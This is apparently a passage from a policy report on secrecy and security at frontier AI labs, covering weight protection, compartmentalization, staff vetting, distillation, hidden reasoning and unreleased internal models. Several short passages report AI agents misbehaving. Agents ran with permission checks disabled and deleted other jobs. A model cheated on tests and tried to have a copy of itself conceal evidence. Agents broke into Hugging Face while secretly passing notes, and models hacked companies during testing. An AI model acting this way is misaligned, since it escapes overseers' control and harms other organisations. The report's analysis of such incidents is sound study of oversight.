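Such a limit only delays a theft, and it fails if nobody notices within those 18 days. A thief can halve the time by storing each weight with half as many bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality, or cut it by nine-tenths by finding ten separate routes out, each with its own limit. When Anthropic introduced the limits in 2025, it called them preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief could hardly finish before being noticed.

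Hardware can protect weights while a model is running. A computer can keep the weights encrypted on its disk, but it normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that machine might then copy them. Some processors decrypt data only inside a protected area that the administrator cannot read. OpenAI's phrase "hardware-backed security" could refer to such processors, or to simpler measures such as storing encryption keys on a dedicated chip.

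The strictest option is an air gap, which means keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. In 2025 Anthropic thought this might eventually be necessary. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its safety roadmap that, by May 2026, early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. One obstacle is that a model that answers customers over the internet needs some connection to it.

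Anthropic also does not claim that ASL-3 can stop the employees with the most access. The standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It therefore does not cover anyone who can legitimately use two-party control. It also excludes state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically.

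Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten main controls as the February one, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company blacked out caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can learn what kinds of controls Anthropic uses but not which ones have known weaknesses.

### Why research needs compartments

The last column of the table shows why the same defenses don't work for algorithmic insights. A connection so slow that a weight file would take half a year to transfer can send a document about a training method in eight seconds. An employee can also describe the method in conversation, without using the network.

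Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight. A lab can respond by securing each place where the insight exists, such as laptops, documents and chat channels, and by using compartmentalization to reduce the number of those places. The RAND team treats compartmentalization as the central principle of insight security. Their framework divides information, staff and computer systems more strictly from ISL2 to ISL5, so that fewer people know the whole of anything important.

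Suppose 100 researchers are working on a new training method and each knows all of it. A spy needs to recruit only one. If the lab splits them into five groups of 20, each knowing a different fifth of the method, the spy needs at least five sources. But only 950 of the 4,950 pairs of researchers who might compare notes are now in the same group, so the lab forbids about four-fifths of the conversations that could have produced new ideas. In practice, a few leaders must also know how the parts fit together, which makes them the obvious targets.

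Because of this cost, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the highest levels to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. They accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second. The two protections are still connected, because someone who steals the weights can sometimes work out techniques that went into them.

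Compartmentalization works badly for some insights. Engineers outside the original team often need to know a technique to apply it, and an idea that fits into two sentences cannot usefully be split into parts. Other insights become visible once a product is on sale. The RAND team gives the example of the reasoning model, a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Restricting who at OpenAI knew about o1 could hide that concept only until the model's release, although details of the training could stay secret for longer.

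Tents also do little against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this before speeding up its own clampdown. Distillation requires only the answers a model gives its users, so keeping more employees out of a project would not have prevented it. The tents make more sense as a defense against spies and departing staff, or as a response to a general fear of Chinese competitors.

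### Comparison with government need-to-know

US officials classify information by the damage its release could do. Anthropic similarly grades its models by danger rather than commercial value, although it decides for itself what counts as dangerous. It applies ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model it considers less dangerous, doesn't require them.

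It is harder for outsiders to see how labs grade research by sensitivity. Anthropic's 2024 plans included "multiple clearance levels", data classification, and role-based permissions that would cover training techniques. The plans were non-binding and described future safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what its researchers can open today. Any grades on its files would be set by company policy rather than law.

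A lab's software can enforce some rules that the government leaves partly to people. Someone sending nuclear weapon data could forget to check the recipient's clearance, or deliberately break the rule. Under two-party control, the software refuses a request for access unless a second person approves it. Access can also expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

Logging is less complete. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a very sensitive group of computers. The company wasn't recording that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it, because it has no record to check. The company aims to have central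 records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to search them for suspicious behavior by both people and AI systems. Need-to-know rules were designed for people, so labs will have to work out for themselves what information an AI agent needs.

Anthropic also shares some sensitive information far more widely than a need-to-know rule would allow. It removed details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current defenses to attackers, but every full-time employee receives the complete version.

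The company's recommendations for the industry are stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that once AI can replace their research staff or dramatically speed up progress, labs should adopt compartmentalization, monitoring and other controls strong enough to bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. These controls are meant to stop insiders from misusing the models rather than to keep secrets. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

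Labs differ most clearly from government in who grants access, which at a lab is a manager or colleague. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that every user of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, must hold at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network. The most capable Claude Gov model at that time was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public. The clearance requirement therefore had more to do with the government's networks and the work done on them than with keeping the underlying model secret.

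### Comparison with other companies

Most of these measures are ordinary for a company with valuable secrets. Anthropic said that many of its new controls, including two-party control and approved-software lists, followed the practice of other security-conscious organizations. It described the limits on outgoing data as more unusual and experimental. Anthropic has some interest in presenting its security as both strong and conventional, but the point is supported by its outside certifications, such as ISO 27001, an information security standard that isn't specific to AI.

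Tents and a closed building are also within the normal range of corporate secrecy. Coca-Cola let only two people know its formula at a time, which is stricter than anything the press has reported about OpenAI or Meta. The labs cannot copy this, since hundreds of people may need to work on a model.

A few measures go beyond the usual corporate precautions. OpenAI reportedly keeps core technology on computers that are never connected to the internet. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights to lure intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for hidden listening devices. The decoys are a variation on a common security technique, but the sweeps would guard against professional spies, whether they work for a government or a competitor.

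## Are lab employees vetted like people with security clearances?

Frontier labs do not vet employees as thoroughly as the US government vets people for security clearances, though they have begun hiring former intelligence officers and monitoring their own staff. A lab can't search the government's files or prosecute an applicant for lying, and employment law forbids some questions and tests that a clearance can involve.

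### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 that includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff.

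These hires are part of a wider increase. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Both labs were growing fast, which may explain some of the rise.

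OpenAI has advertised for a senior security investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In early 2024, the company had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. The clearance requirement applies to the investigator, not to the researchers under investigation.

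Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Outsiders can't tell from that description whether the vetting looks into debts or foreign contacts, or which jobs it covers.

In the filing for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The attempts to get hired under false identities had already happened, unlike many of the hypothetical risks that companies tend to list in such filings.

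An ordinary background check may not catch an impostor, because a criminal records search on a stolen identity returns the real person's record, which is probably clean. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get technology jobs at US companies.

### The OpenAI bugging case

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Officials said he was trying to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A court filing alleged that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also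 in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

Alfozan's only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

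A judge granted him $1 million bail on November 24. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), which relies on CNBC, instead reports that the judge saw no imminent flight risk. The defence said prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

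The OpenAI bugging case has increased pressure on labs to vet their staff, although an arrest doesn't show what a better background check would have found. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can see.

Vetting matters more when employees have broad access to a company's work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

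### How a security clearance works

People can apply for a US security clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor needs them for classified work. The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks where the applicant has lived and worked over the past ten years, and about relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health history. Lying on the form is a federal crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison.

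Investigators, most of them from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against police, court, credit and government records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbors and coworkers. Some agencies add a polygraph, or lie detector test.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the results against 13 guidelines. The director of national intelligence issued them in December 2016 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, and they took effect in June 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. An applicant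 with a brother in Beijing, for instance, may still be cleared, depending on how close the two are, what the brother does and whether a foreign government could use him to pressure the applicant.

If doubt remains about a person, the adjudicator must decide in favor of national security and refuse the clearance. By contrast, when officials doubt whether a document should be classified, the rule favors openness.

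The government keeps vetting people after it grants them a clearance. It used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders about every five years and Secret holders about every ten. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records. Clearance holders must also report certain foreign contacts and most personal travel abroad.

Someone who is refused a clearance generally gets written reasons, can reply with a lawyer's help, and can appeal. Contractors' employees can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess the government's judgment of an individual.

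A standard commercial check usually covers only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. A lab may well do more for sensitive jobs.

| Item | US security clearance | Typical employer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A government agency or cleared contractor | Any employer |
| What the applicant discloses | Homes, jobs, relatives, foreign ties, debts, drug use, some health history | Identity, education and past jobs |
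| Records | Police, court, credit and government files | Court records and past employers, sometimes credit |
| Interviews | Applicant and acquaintances, for Top Secret | Usually references the applicant names |
| Polygraph | At some agencies | Illegal as routine screening |
| Citizenship | US citizens only, with narrow exceptions | Permission to work in the United States |
| Penalty for lying | Refusal, and possible prosecution | Rejection or dismissal |
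| Checks after hiring | Continuous vetting and a duty to report | Whatever the employer chooses |
| Challenge | Written reasons, a reply and an appeal | A chance to dispute errors in an outside firm's report |

Checks after hiring may matter most to a lab. Gekker and colleagues cite the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. According to prosecutors, Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022. A check when he was hired could not have uncovered the theft because it had not yet begun.

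Even excellent vetting does little to prevent carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see a major risk in employees who let secrets slip in conversations or conference talks, and such employees might pass any loyalty investigation.

### What a private employer may not do

Security advisers have suggested that AI companies look into employees' finances and social circles and even give them polygraphs, according to 虎嗅网. Routine polygraphs would be illegal under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring or asking employees or applicants to take a lie detector test.

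The act exempts investigations of a specific loss, explicitly including industrial espionage. A company may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the property in question and the company reasonably suspects that person. It must explain its grounds in writing, and it can't fire anyone over the result, or over a refusal, without other evidence. OpenAI might therefore have been able to request a test after finding the recorder, but not to screen its engineers in advance.

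Another exemption, for national security, lets the federal government test contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes if the contractor works for the Defense Department or one of several intelligence agencies. A lab with such a contract is not allowed to run these tests itself.

Laws against discrimination limit how a lab can respond to fears about a particular country. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more workers from treating people worse because of their national origin. A lab cannot reject a Chinese American applicant because it believes people with roots in China are more likely to spy. It may ask everyone in a sensitive job about ties to foreign governments, but it would have a weak legal defense if it followed up only on the answers of people from one country.

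The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents when hiring, unless the candidates are equally qualified. This protection does not cover people on temporary visas, such as the H-1B visa common in technology. But some federal appeals courts read an older civil rights law, Section 1981, as barring private discrimination against noncitizens.

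Both statutes make exceptions for government requirements. An employer may insist on citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII also lets an employer reject someone who has not met the requirements of a federal security program for the job. The government may therefore later require a lab to exclude someone whom the lab could not legally have excluded on its own initiative.

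The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. Before buying one, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The act also bars these reports from including some old information, such as arrests more than seven years ago. That limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would include nearly every research post at a frontier lab.

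The act restricts vetting less than the polygraph law does, because it mainly regulates how checks are done. It doesn't cover checks by a lab's own staff, and it relaxes the notice rules for investigations of suspected misconduct at work. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab there can lawfully check whether a researcher is deep in debt.

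Health is harder to investigate. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally prevents an employer from asking about disabilities, including psychiatric ones, before it makes a job offer. After making an offer, the employer may ask only if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone is an employee, the questions have to relate to the work.

### A proposal for government background checks

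In a July 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues propose that the government help vet people in sensitive jobs at AI companies, because labs lack the government's records and legal powers. The government could extend the clearance process to AI researchers who do no classified work, or run a narrower investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. In either case, the level of vetting would determine which systems and weights a person could use, and checks would continue after hiring.

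The proposal would need new legal authority and criteria for which companies must take part. Today an employer can hire an applicant despite a warning sign in a background report, but a binding government check would take away that choice. A voluntary check would give the lab information and still let it decide whom to hire, so it would be closer to a private reference than to a clearance.

The idea came out of a ranking exercise. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added projects and scored each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on each. They combined the results in a formula:

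cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance scores, they converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives the top score far more weight than the others. If all 14 participants scored a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by about 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14).

Background checks averaged 24.2 for importance, outside the top ten, and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness.

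| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Government-backed background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |

The hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness because it would be easy to build. The researchers rated the deterrence strategy the most important project, but it ranked below background checks once they accounted for effort and existing work.

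The paper ranks background checks 10th for cost-effectiveness, but its appendix ranks them 11th. The researchers added them to the final list to fill a place left by merging three overlapping projects. The experts also disagreed about them more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.13 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89. The ratings show that some well-placed people consider background checks worthwhile, but a panel this small can't establish that they would stop spies.

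### Researchers from abroad

The main objection is that clearances are for US citizens, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Of those working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and 25 percent elsewhere.

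These figures record where people studied, which is an imperfect guide to birthplace and a worse one to citizenship. They also include researchers at universities and are four years old. Many of the researchers will have settled in the US. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 still were. Some may have become citizens, although adjudicators would still ask about their families in China.

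A strict citizenship rule could therefore force out a large share of labs' talent. It could also help rivals, because researchers who lost their jobs would take what they know to another employer, possibly abroad. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and make a lab less attractive to top talent.

One option is to vet in tiers, with the deepest checks for the few people whose access is most dangerous. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 370 of them citizens, and only 50 people need standing access to the weights. It can fill those posts with citizens and spare everyone else the deepest checks. But if 600 people need to know its important training techniques, at least 230 of them will be noncitizens. Tiers therefore work much better for protecting weights than algorithmic insights. The NSA's idea of clearances for cryptography work would also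 apply to a limited group.

The government could also exempt some noncitizens. It can already grant a noncitizen with rare expertise a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access to specific information up to the Secret level. Agencies treat these authorizations as exceptions, so a lab could hardly staff much of its research that way. Congress could create a broader version for AI, but investigators would still struggle to verify an applicant's past in a country whose government will not cooperate.

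The United States also has agreements that let it accept an ally's assurance that one of the ally's citizens holds a clearance. These could help a British or Canadian researcher but not Chinese citizens, who are probably the largest foreign group and the one that most worries US officials. The narrower investigation that Gekker and colleagues suggest is more promising here because it could check for foreign intelligence links without a citizenship rule.

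### Travel restrictions in China

China has reportedly taken a more direct approach by limiting its AI staff's travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company, High-Flyer, was holding some of their passports.

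The reporting duties resemble those of Americans with clearances, who also have to tell the government about trips abroad. Holding passports goes much further. A US company that kept an employee's passport to stop them from working elsewhere could be committing a federal crime. An American with a clearance can resign and travel, though the duty to protect classified information continues for life.

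DeepSeek's travel limits seem meant to protect what its researchers know and to stop foreign companies from hiring them. The limits cannot be meant to keep the weights of its leading models secret, because DeepSeek publishes those weights.

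## Whom is the secrecy meant to keep out?

A frontier lab keeps secrets from competitors, foreign states and the public, and its reasons differ for each. Companies often combine these reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns of competitors that cheaply copy its models' abilities and of authoritarian governments that could use the copies for cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

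Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. A lab's fear of foreign states is therefore its only motive for secrecy that closely resembles a lawful ground for classification.

### What each audience could do with a secret

The secrets a lab keeps from competitors are mainly its methods and plans, because a rival that learned them could catch up or time its own release to do damage. Labs usually protect these secrets with confidentiality agreements, terms of service and lawsuits, but they also use some technical measures. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make its Claude Fable 5 model less effective, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop a competing model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

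These secrets usually last months rather than years, because rivals find the technique themselves or a product reveals it. Until then, a lab could safely share it with anyone who doesn't build models and won't pass it on, such as a regulator or an auditor under contract.

Foreign states are more interested in the weights and in dangerous know-how, such as unpatched software flaws that a model has discovered. The danger is military or criminal use, and the defenses are physical security and counterintelligence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats industrial espionage as one way China could catch up, separate from getting more computing power or training on American models' answers. Governments can also exclude people by nationality. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a US directive of June 12 barred all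 non-US nationals, including foreign employees of US companies, from two Anthropic models.

A lab's weights lose most of their value to a spy once anyone can download a model that is just as good. Dangerous knowledge can remain a threat much longer. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once enough people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely. Only vetted officials and a few specialists could safely be given such knowledge. Hardly anyone outside the lab needs the weights, since an evaluator can test a model while it runs on the lab's computers.

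Labs mostly hide failed safety tests, accidents and the strength of their unreleased models from the public. They fear harm to themselves through lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation. They can often keep this information secret just by not disclosing it. For example, a company doesn't need strict security to hide an accident that nobody outside noticed.

A lab can keep an accident secret indefinitely, because competitors won't discover it independently, as they eventually would a training method. The accident comes out if the lab reports it, an employee leaks it or a victim complains. Once the lab has fixed the problem and removed details that would help an attacker, it could safely tell almost anyone what happened.

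The groups being kept out overlap. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete commercially with the American labs and are based in China, the country that most worries US officials. A lab also can't publish a training method for citizens without revealing it to rivals. It can, however, show the details to someone in confidence and publish conclusions that don't depend on those details.

### Telling an auditor but not a rival

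A reason for keeping information from one audience often doesn't apply to another. If a lab fears that competitors will copy a technique, it should hide the technique from competitors and from people likely to tell them. That fear doesn't explain hiding it from an auditor who has no model to improve, and it is even less of a reason to hide a failed safety test, which reveals little about how to train a model.

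Labs already make exceptions of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared a wide range of non-public information, including how they used and monitored AI internally. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models.

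OpenAI has told an industry group more than it told the public. In September 2026, it accused people working for Moonshot of helping to extract hidden information from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the accusation and declined to say more "for security reasons". But OpenAI did share information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading labs.

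Warning competitors made sense, because OpenAI said the competitors' models had the same vulnerability. Publishing the evidence might have taught Moonshot how to avoid detection next time. But OpenAI could still have let an independent investigator check the accusation. Anthropic was somewhat more forthcoming when it accused Moonshot in February, saying that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

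### Every extra reader is another possible leak

The best argument against sharing information with auditors is that they leak too. In July 2025, a staffer at the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

An auditor may also be a better target for a spy than any one lab employee. METR received non-public information from four competing companies, so a spy who got into its files might learn about all four. A lab can discipline its own staff and monitor their laptops, but it has much less control over an outside auditor's staff or laptops.

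How much an extra reader adds to the risk depends on how many people already know. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 10 people know, the chance of a leak is 9.6 percent, and five auditors raise it to 14 percent. If 300 people know, the chance is already 95.1 percent, and the same five auditors raise it to 95.3 percent. So the argument is strong for a secret known to a handful of people, such as an undisclosed weakness in the lab's defenses, but weak for something that hundreds of researchers discuss every day. Real leaks are not independent, and auditors may be more or less careful than staff, but the pattern holds for any small risk per person.

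A lab can also limit what a leak would reveal. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the model over the internet and did not need a copy of the weights. A careless evaluator could have exposed test results or an access key, but OpenAI could have canceled the key.

Confidential access has a different weakness: the auditor may not be free to publish what it finds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

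The public still learned a good deal about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior, none of which would help a competitor build a better model. METR reported that it had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had previously evaluated with the same setup. It also disclosed that OpenAI had reported internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

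### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. These may include false starts and checks that the answer omits. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, labs usually hide the raw chain of thought from users because it is a prime target for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning" and says that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

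Anthropic has become stricter over time about showing its models' reasoning. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, and Anthropic told users to contact its sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw text. The newest models return no reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they request a summary.

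By the labs' own account, the threat from rivals is real. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But much of the traffic sought ordinary answers about coding and the use of software tools rather than the model's reasoning, and a lab can't hide those answers without giving up the product.

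Both labs say their newer defenses work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how much text gets out, not how much a rival's model improves.

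The evidence on that second question conflicts. OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that a rival may be able to copy reasoning ability without ever getting the full hidden text. If that is right, hiding the text may slow rivals less than the labs hope, while outside researchers still lose access to it.

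The labs say this secrecy serves safety as well as business. They argue that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* includes a section on national security. This safety argument is a reason to keep the text from any developer likely to release a dangerous copy, foreign or not. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to read the text to check whether a model is misbehaving.

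OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring the chain of thought among the company's layers of defense. O'Shei objects that customers lose this protection when the reasoning is hidden from them. He writes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a customer who can't see it may notice the problem only after the damage is done.

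Summaries are a partial substitute for a model's full reasoning. But according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, outsiders have few ways to check how faithful a summary is to the full text, or how faithful that text is to what the model computed. The article proposes letting businesses that use AI for critical tasks see the full reasoning, giving safety researchers enough data to test their methods, and allowing regulators to audit decisions.

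A rival could pretend to be one of those researchers. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its sign-up paths for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Opening access to anyone with a university email address would therefore be a mistake.

Volume is a better way to tell the two apart. The smallest campaign Anthropic described involved 150,000 exchanges. A researcher looking for deception might learn a lot from 1,000 carefully chosen exchanges, less than 1 percent as many. A lab could verify researchers' identities, cap how much they read and show them the text on its own computers. METR has already received raw reasoning from four labs, so sharing it is technically possible, but access currently depends on an invitation from the lab.

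### Models that stay inside the lab

Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model it has not released to the public. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes it from public release by its lower safeguards (the model may, for instance, refuse fewer requests), privileged access (it may work directly on the company's code) and privileged application (it may help build its successor).

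*The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in August 2025, argues that unreleased AI models are both a national advantage and an overlooked danger. Leading models spend months inside a lab before release. As they become better at research, a company has more reason to keep them to itself, because selling access would give competitors the same help. A foreign state also has more reason to steal them early, because waiting for the public release would leave it months behind.

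Secrecy protects against that theft, but it also prevents the public, policymakers and outside auditors from seeing the risks. The essay therefore asks for both stronger security and more disclosure to the government. It suggests that officials require information about the most capable internal systems and begin evaluating them earlier in development. These demands are compatible if labs can keep information from foreign spies while sharing it with American regulators.

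The argument gained force on September 29, 2026, when Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that labs often ran their strongest models with important safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported their remarks in October. Chan said that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the tests labs publish may not represent how they actually use the models.

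The companies have tied missing safeguards to particular accidents, though Chan did not. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

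A lab can have good reason to turn safeguards off, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. That doesn't justify keeping the test conditions secret, particularly when the people at risk work at other companies. Those people can learn little from a published score for the public version about a version with its safeguards disabled.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely, and that people inside and outside the labs were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the companies should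 stop training new ones.

The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the internal models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

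A lab that considers a model too dangerous to release can still announce it, describe what it can do and explain the decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The risk that strangers will misuse a model justifies restricting access to it, but not hiding its behavior from a regulator.

Without that effort, a lab that decided not to release a model would become more secretive even if it adopted no new secrecy rule. When a lab releases a model, customers and independent researchers can test it, and the lab usually publishes a system card. An internal model may never be released, so outsiders would depend on voluntary access like METR's, leaks, or whatever reports the law requires.

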